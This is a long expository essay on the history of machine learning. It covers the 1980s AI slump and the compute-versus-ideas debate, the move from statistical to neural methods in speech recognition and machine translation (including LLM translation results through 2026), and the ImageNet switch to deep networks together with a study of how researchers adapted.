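Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s, and then sales slumped. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. The decline came because expert systems fell short of what their sellers had promised. Neural networks did not cause it, since they had hardly any products to offer. Haigh adds that the loss of faith made the field more varied. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without planning from an internal model, and other researchers bred programs by artificial evolution. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which use probability theory to update beliefs as evidence arrives.

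### Backpropagation and the second decline

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train hidden units by backpropagation. The method replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The computer calculates the output for an example and measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Finally, it changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Hooker traces the technique to 1963 and reports that it was reinvented in 1976, so a version existed before Minsky and Papert published their book.

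The early demonstrations were small. Papert described a network that needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR. Researchers at Bell Labs later got more useful results by training networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. In 1996, NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines.

Other statistical methods soon competed with neural networks. Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues, also at Bell Labs, developed the support vector machine in the early 1990s. Suppose that each example is a list of numbers **x**ᵢ with a label *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1. The machine looks for weights **w** and a constant *b* that

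minimise ‖**w**‖² subject to *y*ᵢ(**w**·**x**ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example.

The gap between the two classes is 2/‖**w**‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest gap. Practical versions allow some examples to fall on the wrong side but penalize them. To separate classes that no straight line can divide, the machine also uses combinations of the inputs. For XOR the product *x*₁*x*₂ is enough, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ exceeds 0.5 only when exactly one input is on. This product plays the same role as the hidden unit the perceptron lacked, but a mathematical function called a kernel supplies it without training a hidden layer.

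Support vector machines had practical advantages over neural networks. Their training had a single best solution, which standard algorithms could find, whereas a neural network could end up with different results depending on its starting weights. Support vector machines also worked well with a few thousand examples, which was often all that researchers had. For images, people typically designed the features by hand and used the learning algorithm only for the final classification.

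Neural networks declined less steeply this time than in the 1960s. They had their own conference from 1987 on, but the standard AI textbook of 1995 gave them one chapter out of 27. According to Communications of the ACM, they stayed marginal until the 2010s, when results such as AlexNet's in the 2012 ImageNet contest changed people's minds.

### Did the field lose decades?

In "The Lost Decades", her chapter on neural networks, Hooker attributes the delay mostly to hardware rather than to Minsky and Papert. Training a network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles instructions one at a time and fetches data through a single narrow channel, so deep networks quickly exhausted its capacity. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor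 cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with two such cores and four GPUs.

Figures for computing power help to separate what was impossible from what nobody tried. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a typical AI program ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. By 2000, according to his chart *AI's Sudden Boil*, the figure was 1,000 MIPS. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of arithmetic operations used to train 123 notable systems. That number rose from about 3 × 10⁴ in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, doubling about every 21 months, and then began to double about every six months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

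The table divides some of these totals by Moravec's speeds. It counts one instruction as one arithmetic operation and ignores the limits of memory, and both assumptions make the old machines look more capable than they were. The first row is TD-Gammon, a neural network from the early 1990s that played backgammon very well. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated that training it took 2 × 10¹³ operations.

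| System | Operations to train | Time at 1 MIPS (1960–1990) | Time at 1,000 MIPS (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 8 months | 6 hours |
| Notable system of 2010 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 years | 2 days |
| Large system of late 2015 | 4 × 10²¹ | 130 million years | 130,000 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 trillion years | 16 billion years |

A well-funded laboratory could have trained something like TD-Gammon in the 1970s if it had known how and had been willing to tie up an expensive computer for most of a year. Papert, a critic of the revival, thought the networks of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Work on small networks was therefore delayed by perhaps fifteen years, though how much this delay mattered is less clear. A computer engineer replied to the TD-Gammon estimate that a neural network has to read all its weights to produce an answer, which made it a poor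 use of scarce memory. The engineer added that earlier digit recognition would have saved the post office only a little money.

The argument that AI lost decades is much weaker for large networks. Nobody could have bought 130 million years of computer time on any budget, and millions of labelled photographs would have been hard to assemble before the web. If more people had worked on neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, they would have reached the limits of their machines sooner.

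However, money as well as technology determined how much computation researchers had. Moravec explains that his figure stayed at 1 MIPS because AI projects used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. If a few projects had kept their old budgets, they might have had about a thousand times more computing power. Chess programmers did get such machines, because computer companies wanted the prestige. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec's claim that hardware sets the pace, asking whether the field should then give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Leading AI companies have since done something similar by concentrating computation in a few very large training runs.

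A larger community might also have changed the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers who write algorithms for machines that are not yet common help to create a market for them. Engineers built special computers for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was too little demand to fund the next version. The games industry eventually financed the parallel processors that neural networks needed. Hooker cites attempts to use GPUs for neural networks from 2004 onwards, eight years before AlexNet. The second decline probably delayed neural networks by at most those eight years, when the necessary chips were on sale but the people who might have used them sooner were working on other methods.

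### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, drew a more general conclusion from such reversals. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which make use of growing computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. The pattern he describes has four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
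2. This helps in the short term and is personally satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation through search or learning.

Sutton's examples include chess, where a program that searched enormous numbers of moves beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, where search and learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years later. In both games, most specialists had tried to reproduce human understanding. Sutton thinks they made this mistake because they assumed that computing power would stay constant, when it grew massively over periods slightly longer than a research project. He also argues that work on human knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods, so a dominant approach can delay its successor.

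Sutton puts search, one of the earliest techniques of symbolic AI, on the winning side together with learning, so he isn't claiming in his essay that neural networks beat symbolic AI. Expert systems are a better example of the losing side, since they depended on rules that people had to write one by one.

The history of computer chess is also less one-sided than Sutton suggests. Moravec attributed forty years of progress to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves examined, but also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and careful adjustment of how programs score a position. Sutton notes that modern vision systems still build in convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. People discovered that this assumption is useful and built it in. Sutton's lesson is therefore partly about which human knowledge to build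 in, but he gives no rule for deciding this in advance.

If an idea can win because it suits the available chips, as Hooker argues, then the fact that it improves with more computation doesn't prove that it was the best idea. Sutton's "general methods" would then be general only for the machines that manufacturers happened to build. *Beyond Moore's Law* gives the example of text diffusion, an alternative to the current design of language models that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

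He also relied on the cost of computation continuing to fall exponentially, but Hooker warned a year later that the end of Moore's law meant more computing power was no longer guaranteed. So far, the amount of computation used in AI has kept growing. Sevilla and colleagues found that after 2010 it grew far faster than Moore's law, which is possible only if developers also spend more on each system. But spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever, and when its growth slows, progress would slow too for a method that needs ten times more computation for each improvement.

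In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds. Pearl, who dismissed current methods as "just fitting a curve to data", thinks a system needs a model of causes, partly designed by people, to work out the effects of an intervention. In 1988 Papert predicted that neural networks, like brute-force search, would "scale very badly" beyond toy problems. This was a reasonable worry about the networks of the time, but it turned out to be wrong.

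Even with these objections, the expert system fails as a route to general intelligence, but they do show that building in knowledge was not simply wasted effort. Until general methods overtook them, knowledge-based programs were often the best available. A chess player who bought one in 1985 did not have access to the computers of 1997.

### What became of symbolic AI

Symbolic AI survived best where people need an answer that follows exactly from stated rules. In the 1990s, programmers renamed expert-system techniques "business logic" and used them to automate company procedures. Rules also became central to network security. Researchers improved solvers, programs that search for values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Chip designers use them to check that a circuit can never produce a forbidden result. Solvers gained from faster computers much as Sutton would have predicted,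 although they learn little or nothing from large datasets.

Proof checkers have also survived. In a language such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, a mathematician writes each definition and step of a proof in a formal notation. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Writing proofs this way is laborious, and for a long time few mathematicians did it. Neural networks can now do much of the writing, and the checker can catch their mistakes.

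Google DeepMind combined neural networks with symbolic AI in AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024. The company first used a language model to translate about a million mathematical problems into Lean. A neural network then proposed steps towards a proof or disproof of each statement, a search procedure explored the promising ones, and Lean checked the results. Each verified proof became training material for the next round. Because Lean never accepts a false step, the network could train on its own proofs without learning from convincing errors, which is difficult to ensure when people or other networks check the proofs.

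People translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal, although some solutions took up to three days. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points with proofs in ordinary English and no formal checker. Olympiad problems could now be solved without the symbolic part, but experts had to read and grade the English proofs, whereas Lean had already checked AlphaProof's.

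## Speech recognition and machine translation: neural systems overtake statistical ones

Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation have long compared their systems on shared recordings and texts. The scores show the gap between the older statistical methods and deep networks and, in translation, how fast each was improving. Speech researchers began by replacing a single component of their statistical systems, whereas translation researchers replaced almost the whole system. Translation has since changed again, from networks that only translate to large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and then adapt to many tasks.

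### How the older speech recognisers worked

A typical speech recogniser of the 2000s worked in four steps:

1. It cut the recording into short slices called frames and reduced each one to a few dozen numbers describing its mix of frequencies.
2. A hidden Markov model handled the timing. It treated each speech sound as a chain of states, typically three, for the beginning, middle and end. At every frame the speaker could stay in the same state or move to the next, so a long vowel and a short one could match the same chain.
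3. Gaussian mixtures matched the sounds. Each state had its own weighted sum of bell curves, which gave the probability of the frame's numbers if the speaker was in that state.
4. A language model estimated how likely each sequence of words was, and a search procedure looked for the words with the best combined score.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, summarised the views of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Hinton and colleagues thought the field's biggest advance had come nearly four decades earlier, with an algorithm for training hidden Markov models. Gaussian mixtures had been refined so much that they were hard to beat, but they had a basic weakness. If data points lie close to the surface of a sphere, a suitable model can describe them with a few numbers, whereas a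 mixture needs a great many bell curves. Hinton and colleagues expected speech to have a simple underlying structure of this kind, because a speaker controls only a few movements of the mouth and throat. Mixtures also gained little from using several neighbouring frames of audio together.

### Replacing only the mixtures

The new systems kept the hidden Markov model and used a deep network in place of the mixtures. The network takes a window of frames, often eleven, and outputs a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the frames given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

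p(frames | state) = p(state | frames) × p(frames) / p(state)

Since p(frames) is the same for every state, it doesn't affect the comparison. Engineers could therefore divide the network's output by how often each state occurs and leave the rest of the recogniser unchanged.

The old system also produced the new one's training labels. To learn to recognise states, a network needs a label for every frame of its training data, and researchers got these labels by using a Gaussian system to match known transcripts to the recordings. Networks trained on labels from a more accurate system made fewer errors.

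The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. These are the rates that Hinton and colleagues reported, except that the Bing figures count sentences containing any error:

| Test | Hours of training data | Deep network | Mixtures, same data | Mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls, set 1 | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
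| Switchboard telephone calls, set 2 | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% (far more) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |

On the first Switchboard set, the network made a third fewer errors than the older approach. The older approach could nearly match the network's error rate, but only with about six and a half times as much training speech. It also had the advantage of adapting to each speaker and processing the recording several times. At Google, the older approach still made more errors even when trained on much more speech. On broadcast news, the network made only about 7 per cent fewer errors, so no single figure describes how much better the new approach was.

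Neural networks had already failed once to displace mixtures. In the early 1990s researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise the states, but the advantage was small, and engineers mostly used the networks to supply extra inputs to the mixtures. The Switchboard experiments help to explain what changed. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4 per cent on the first set, worse than the mixtures' 27.4. Adding neighbouring frames reduced this to 25.7 per cent, and using seven hidden layers reduced it to 19.6. Better labels and removing unneeded connections accounted for the last point or so of improvement. Depth mattered most, but even a shallow network could beat the mixtures on this test once it had enough context and data.

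Gaussian systems could still improve accuracy after neural networks overtook them. Further training brought the error rate of Google's network to 12.2 per cent, and combining its results with the Gaussian system's lowered it to 11.8. On YouTube, combining the two lowered the error rate by almost another percentage point. Ending all work on Gaussian mixtures in 2012 would therefore have slightly reduced accuracy.

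Speech researchers later removed the other components. In an end-to-end system, a single network learns to turn audio directly into text, without a hidden Markov model or labels for individual frames. Several groups published promising versions from about 2014, and Google put one on its phones in 2019. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is one such system. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe using Whisper to transcribe video clips for a translation test. It almost never punctuated Japanese, so they added a separate model to do it.

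### Phrase-based and neural translation

A phrase-based translation system has a large table of short word sequences and their translations, extracted from human translations. To translate a sentence, it splits the sentence into phrases from the table, chooses a translation for each and tries them in different orders. It keeps the version with the best combined score for phrase choice, phrase order and fluency. A separate language model, trained only on text in the target language, scores fluency. Syntax-based systems use similar statistics but work with grammatical structures, which helps when words have to move a long way, as German verbs often do.

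A neural system has no phrase table. Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh, in lecture slides titled *Neural Machine Translation* (2016), gives the probability of a translation *T* = *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ of a source sentence *S* as

p(*T* | *S*) = p(*y*₁ | *S*) × p(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *S*) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *S*)

One network, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and another, the decoder, produces the translation word by word. In early versions the encoder compressed the whole sentence into a single list of numbers, and quality fell on long sentences. The remedy was attention. The encoder keeps a separate list **h**ⱼ for each source word, and before producing word *i* the decoder calculates a weighted average

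**c**ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ**h**ⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are largest for the source words that matter most at that point. All the parts learn together from pairs of sentences.

A timeline in another set of slides, Sennrich's *NMT*, begins in 1987 with an encoder-decoder that had a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. The next entry is a purely neural system from 2013. In 2015 a system from Montreal was competitive at the yearly WMT contest, the field's main comparison, and in 2016 one from Edinburgh was dominant.

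### What Edinburgh's scores show about the pace

The Edinburgh group entered phrase-based, syntax-based and neural systems in the 2016 contest, so it was still working on the older methods when it compared them with the new one. Sennrich plotted the scores of such systems over several years on the same English-to-German news test. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. The last two columns show the frontier and its yearly gain.

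| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural | Frontier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – | 20.3 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – | 20.9 | 0.6 |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 2.7 |

Between 2015 and 2016 the neural score rose by 5.8 points and the best statistical score by 0.1. If both rose steadily, the neural systems closed the 3.1-point gap in a little over six months. The best score of any system rose by only 2.7 points that year, because more than half of the neural gain went into catching up. That was still about three times the average gain of the two previous years.

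The best statistical score rose by an average of 0.6 points a year from 2013 to 2016. At that rate, statistical systems would have needed more than four years to gain the 2.6 points by which the neural system led, or almost three years at the faster average rate of the syntax-based systems. With the neural system so far ahead, abandoning statistical systems could slow the rise of the best overall score only if later improvements to them would have helped a system that combined both approaches.

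A gain of 5.8 points a year is a poor estimate of the normal speed of neural translation. The 2015 system came from Montreal and the 2016 one from Edinburgh, so the difference reflects a change of laboratory as well as several new techniques. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, split rare words into smaller pieces so that the network could handle words it had not seen whole. They also used machine translation to turn ordinary news text in the target language back into the source language, which gave them more training pairs. An approach may well improve a lot in the year when such techniques are first combined and much less afterwards.

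It is also hard to tell why the statistical systems barely improved in 2016. A tutorial by Luong, Cho and Manning (2016), *Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether phrase-based translation was "mined out". It may have been, but some of the people who might have improved it were already building neural systems. Syntax-based translation had gained 1.8 points the year before, so one flat year is weak evidence that statistical methods had reached their limit.

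BLEU can also rank systems differently from people. At the 2016 contest, human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural system first or joint first in six of the eight translation directions it entered, all except those to and from Russian. For Romanian to English, they preferred it to Edinburgh's phrase-based system even though the neural system's BLEU score was 1.3 points lower. For English to Russian, they ranked PROMT's rule-based system first, although it used an even older approach and its BLEU score was almost 4 points below that of Edinburgh's neural system. The crossing point in the table therefore describes one language pair and one way of scoring.

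### Which errors fell, and where the old method still won

Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues measured how much a person had to change to correct English-to-German translations of lectures from a 2015 contest. Sennrich's slides reproduce their results. The error rate for words that editors replaced, added or deleted was 28.3 per cent for the phrase-based system and 21.7 per cent for the neural one. Errors that required moving words fell from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent, the largest proportional improvement. When the researchers recalculated the first rate using dictionary forms, which ignores wrong endings on the right words, it fell from 23.2 to 18.7 per cent, so the neural system chose better words as well as better endings.

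These improvements make sense because a phrase table covers only a few words at a time, whereas the decoder can use the whole source sentence and everything it has produced so far. But the new systems also made mistakes that were harder to notice. In one of Sennrich's examples, a German sentence reports that Fed officials reversed some cuts. The phrase-based system missed the separated part of the German verb and wrote that the Fed representatives made the cuts. The neural system got the verb right but changed the Fed to FedEx. It also translated the English idiom "bends over backwards" literally into German, while the phrase-based system used a natural equivalent.

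Speech and translation also differed in how much training data the neural systems needed. In speech, deep networks needed less than mixture models to reach the same accuracy. In translation, the phrase-based method still performed better when there was little translated text to learn from. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, listed the amount of training data as a problem, along with rare words, long sentences and text from an unfamiliar subject area. By then Google, Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization had all adopted neural translation. Adopting it was reasonable for widely used languages, but someone translating a language with few texts had good reason to wait.

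### Replacing one component or the whole system

Speech researchers could replace the mixtures with a neural network because the hidden Markov model used them only to score each state. The network could supply those scores without doing anything else better than the old system. Years of work on timing, language models and search remained useful, and improvements to the old recogniser helped to train the new one. Researchers probably had less retraining to do as well, since specialists in search or language modelling could carry on with much the same work.

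A neural translator had to match the old system at everything at once. This probably delayed the point at which neural systems overtook statistical ones, since a network that was better at word order but worse at rare words could still be worse overall. Researchers tried partial replacements first. In 2015, Graham Neubig and colleagues used a neural model to choose among another system's candidate translations, and found the results more grammatical. In 2016, a combination of several systems tied with Edinburgh's neural system for first place in translating English to Romanian. But phrase-based translation made its worst errors because it treated a sentence as short pieces, and no single new component could entirely fix that.

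Replacing the whole translation system made more old work obsolete, including phrase tables, reordering rules and much of the software that searched through them. The translated texts, the yearly contest and many of the people remained. Barry Haddow, who helped build the 2016 neural system, and Philipp Koehn, who described its weaknesses a year later, both helped organise the 2025 contest. On Edinburgh's test, dropping the old methods lost little compared with the gain in speed, although a single BLEU score would not show much about lost ability with idioms or rare languages.

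### Large language models replace dedicated translators

In slides from 2016, Sennrich briefly considered treating a sentence and its translation as one long sequence and training a single language model on such sequences. He argued against this, partly because a translator already has the source sentence and does not need to predict it. LLMs now translate in much this way. The same network reads the source text as part of a prompt and continues with the translation. Most of the text LLMs are trained on is ordinary writing that is not paired with a translation.

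*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In the 2025 contest, most of the 36 entries used LLMs, usually after additional training on translation. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs, according to Kocmi and colleagues. Human translations were in the winning group for only 6 of 15 pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task.

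The gap in 2026 depends heavily on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), used LLMs to grade translations from 0 to 100:

| Test | Microsoft Translator | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 33 languages, to and from English | 89.1 | 95.2 |
| 64 languages with less text, to and from English | 79.4 | 93.8 |
| WMT26 contest texts | 66.5 | 89.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol leads a dedicated translation service by more than twice as much on the languages with less text as on the others. Earlier neural systems, by contrast, lost to phrase-based ones when data was scarce. One likely reason for the LLM's larger lead is that LLMs can also learn a language from untranslated text.

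The exact size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. On a second automatic measure, the lead on the contest texts was 15 points rather than 23. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two models that graded the translations, also received the highest score. In the 2025 contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. These results also compare systems at a single date, so they can't show how much faster translation now improves than it would have with dedicated networks.

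Translation researchers now spend much of their effort adapting LLMs. WMT (2026) offered contestants a tutorial on fine-tuning Hunyuan, Tencent's model. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists five entries in the general task with "agent" or "agentic" in their titles. The University of Amsterdam's entry, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), has a model translate a text and then improve its translation, and uses a model to judge which of two versions is better. Such systems can be expensive to run, and Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) report on a separate contest to make LLMs smaller and faster for translation in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*.

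Some LLMs are still built specifically for translation. The largest Hy-MT3 model, one such LLM, uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time and scored 85.6 on the WMT26 texts, 4 points below GPT-6.1-Sol. Even the smallest Hy-MT3 model had a higher average than Microsoft Translator across Tencent's general tests. A company that needs cheap translation may still prefer a specialised system, but that system is now likely to be an LLM too.

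Dedicated neural translation systems are also still in use. In a study presented at the 2026 Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation, a dedicated system that adapts to a customer's earlier translations outperformed commercial LLMs overall, although Gemini Pro beat it on 6 of 14 languages. The WMT26 programme includes a project on Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, in which a dedicated neural model and word lists supply information to a general-purpose LLM. One entry in the general task still used Apertium, a system of dictionaries and hand-written rules, to translate between Northern Sámi and English.

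## Machine learning after 2012: which researchers adapted

Image recognition adopted neural networks before translation did, and most teams switched within a year of a single contest result. Twenty years of publications by machine learning researchers of that period make it possible to compare those who changed direction with those who did not.

### AlexNet and hand-designed features

The ImageNet contest, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could guess five categories for each test picture, and it made an error if none of them was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network, now called AlexNet, that had an error rate of 16.4 per cent. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 per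 cent, according to ImageNet's published results.

The other teams used hand-designed features, which are measurements of a picture that researchers choose in advance. The Oxford team, which came third with 27.0 per cent, worked in four stages:

1. Its program took small patches of the picture at many positions and sizes. For each one it recorded the colours and the directions in which brightness changed.
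2. It compared the patches with a mixture of 1,024 bell curves that described typical patches, much as older speech recognisers used mixtures to describe sounds.
3. It summarised how the picture's patches differed from typical ones in a list of about 135,000 numbers, called a Fisher vector.
4. A support vector machine for each category used these numbers to decide whether the picture belonged to it.

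AlexNet learned all its features from raw pixels and category labels. It had 60 million weights in five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. The Toronto team also used dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training so that the network relies less on peculiarities of the training images.

### How quickly other teams switched

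AlexNet was the only deep network in the 2012 ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the contest's organisers, reports that the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The table combines its figures with those in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* and, for the last two rows, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

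| Year | Best hand-designed entry | Best network | Fall in the lowest error rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | – | 9% |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | – | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | – | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2017 | – | 2.25% | 37% |

The lowest error rate fell faster after 2012, even leaving out that year's drop. It fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 4.7 in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014. But the only evidence of the older approach's pace before the switch comes from the 2010 and 2011 contests, and the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between them. More teams were also competing, with 36 in 2014 alone compared with 21 in the first three contests combined.

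Hand-designed features were still improving when neural networks overtook them. Their best error rate fell by 3.8 percentage points in 2013, more than in either of the two previous years, though it was still 6 points worse than AlexNet's 2012 rate. They could also improve a network's results. Oxford's team cut its 2013 network's error rate from 17.7 to 15.2 per cent by combining it with a layered version of Fisher vectors. But that year's winner reached 11.7 per cent with networks alone, so building better networks helped more than combining the two methods. In 2014 Oxford used much deeper networks and reached 7.3 per cent.

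Hand-designed features lasted longer on a harder task. In 2013 the ImageNet organisers added a contest to find and outline every object in a picture. The University of Amsterdam won it with hand-designed colour features, using a neural network only to rescore the results. Google won the following year using a neural network instead of hand-designed features.

The 2013 entries also show roughly how hard the new approach was to learn. Of the 18 teams that classified pictures that year, nine beat AlexNet's year-old score. At least five of the other nine also used convolutional networks, and one of these had an error rate of 25.2 per cent, worse than the best hand-designed entry. Publishing the design therefore did not make every team competitive within a year. Berkeley's team tried to make the switch easier by releasing a free copy of AlexNet, which had an error rate of 19.2 per cent. The Tokyo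 team that had come second in 2012 kept Fisher vectors in 2013 and had an error rate of 24.4 per cent. In 2014 its successor reached 18.3 per cent, still worse than AlexNet's original result.

### Measuring how far researchers moved

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, revised in October 2026, Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li studied the careers of 5,359 machine learning researchers. Each had published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. Bao, Lu and Li counted the researchers' papers at these conferences from 2003 to 2022, and treated 2013 as the first year of the new period.

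Bao and colleagues measured persistence by how closely a researcher's papers in one year resemble that person's earlier papers. A language model called SPECTER2 converts titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, so that papers with similar content get similar lists. Most researchers have many more earlier papers than new ones, so the team compared the new papers with a random sample of the same number of old ones, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages about 41. Someone who applies deep learning to a familiar problem scores lower than someone who keeps using their earlier method on it.

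The measure of impact is citation rank. A paper at the 60th percentile has more citations than 60 per cent of the papers from the same conference and year, and a researcher's impact is the average rank of that year's papers. In simplified form, the regression is

impactᵢₜ = *β*₁*P*ᵢₜ + *β*₂(*P*ᵢₜ × *D*ₜ) + controlsᵢₜ + *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *P*ᵢₜ is the persistence of researcher *i* in year *t*, and *D*ₜ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term *α*ᵢ absorbs everything about a researcher that stays the same, such as talent, and *γ*ₜ absorbs whatever affected everyone in a given year. The controls are the researcher's impact the year before and the number, status and familiarity of the co-authors. What remains, *ε*ᵢₜ, is unexplained.

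Before 2013, persistence was practically unrelated to impact (*β*₁ = −0.002). Afterwards, each extra point of persistence was associated with a citation rank about 0.18 percentile points lower. In a similar regression for the number of papers, ten extra points of persistence after 2013 were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year.

Suppose two equally able researchers have similar records and co-authors, but one scores 25 for persistence and the other, who stayed closer to their old work, scores 65. The model predicts that the second researcher's papers will average about 7 percentile points lower in citation rank, for example at the 47th percentile instead of the 54th. But the second researcher also publishes about 1.1 more papers a year. If the first publishes one paper and the second publishes two, the second has the larger total even after weighting each paper by its citation rank.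 Bao and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole range of persistence, so their results don't show that researchers who stayed closer to their old work contributed less overall.

The difference looks larger among the most highly cited. The table's last column gives the proportion of researchers' yearly results that ranked in the top tenth by citations, calculated from the study's counts.

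| Persistence after 2012 | Share of yearly results | Share of papers | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 25–50 | 59.7% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
| 50–75 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| 75–100 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

Some of this difference is probably statistical. Persistent researchers publish more papers, and the average rank of ten papers is much less likely to be very high than the rank of one paper. A researcher with one excellent paper and nine ordinary ones would not appear in the top tenth.

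### Who adapted slowly

Researchers stayed closer to their earlier work after a productive year. Each additional paper that year was associated with about 3.2 more points of persistence. Larger teams and teams whose members had often worked together also stayed closer to their earlier work.

Bao and colleagues describe these slower researchers as previously successful, but persistence was only weakly related to how highly cited researchers were. Ranking ten percentile points higher in citations in the previous year was associated with only 0.15 more points of persistence. The researchers who moved least had a method or subject that reliably produced papers, and they had the most output to lose by learning something else. If their expertise lost value while they were still active, newcomers could have gained room to succeed without the death of a leading scientist, which is what made room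 for them in the biomedical fields that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

### Limits of the persistence study

The study shows a correlation, which may not be causal. A researcher may move towards deep learning because of an unusually good idea or a new job with better equipment, and either could raise citations by itself. Leaving aside fixed differences between people and between years, the model's variables together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in citation rank. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. The difference in citation rank was about one percentile point, which could be due to chance.

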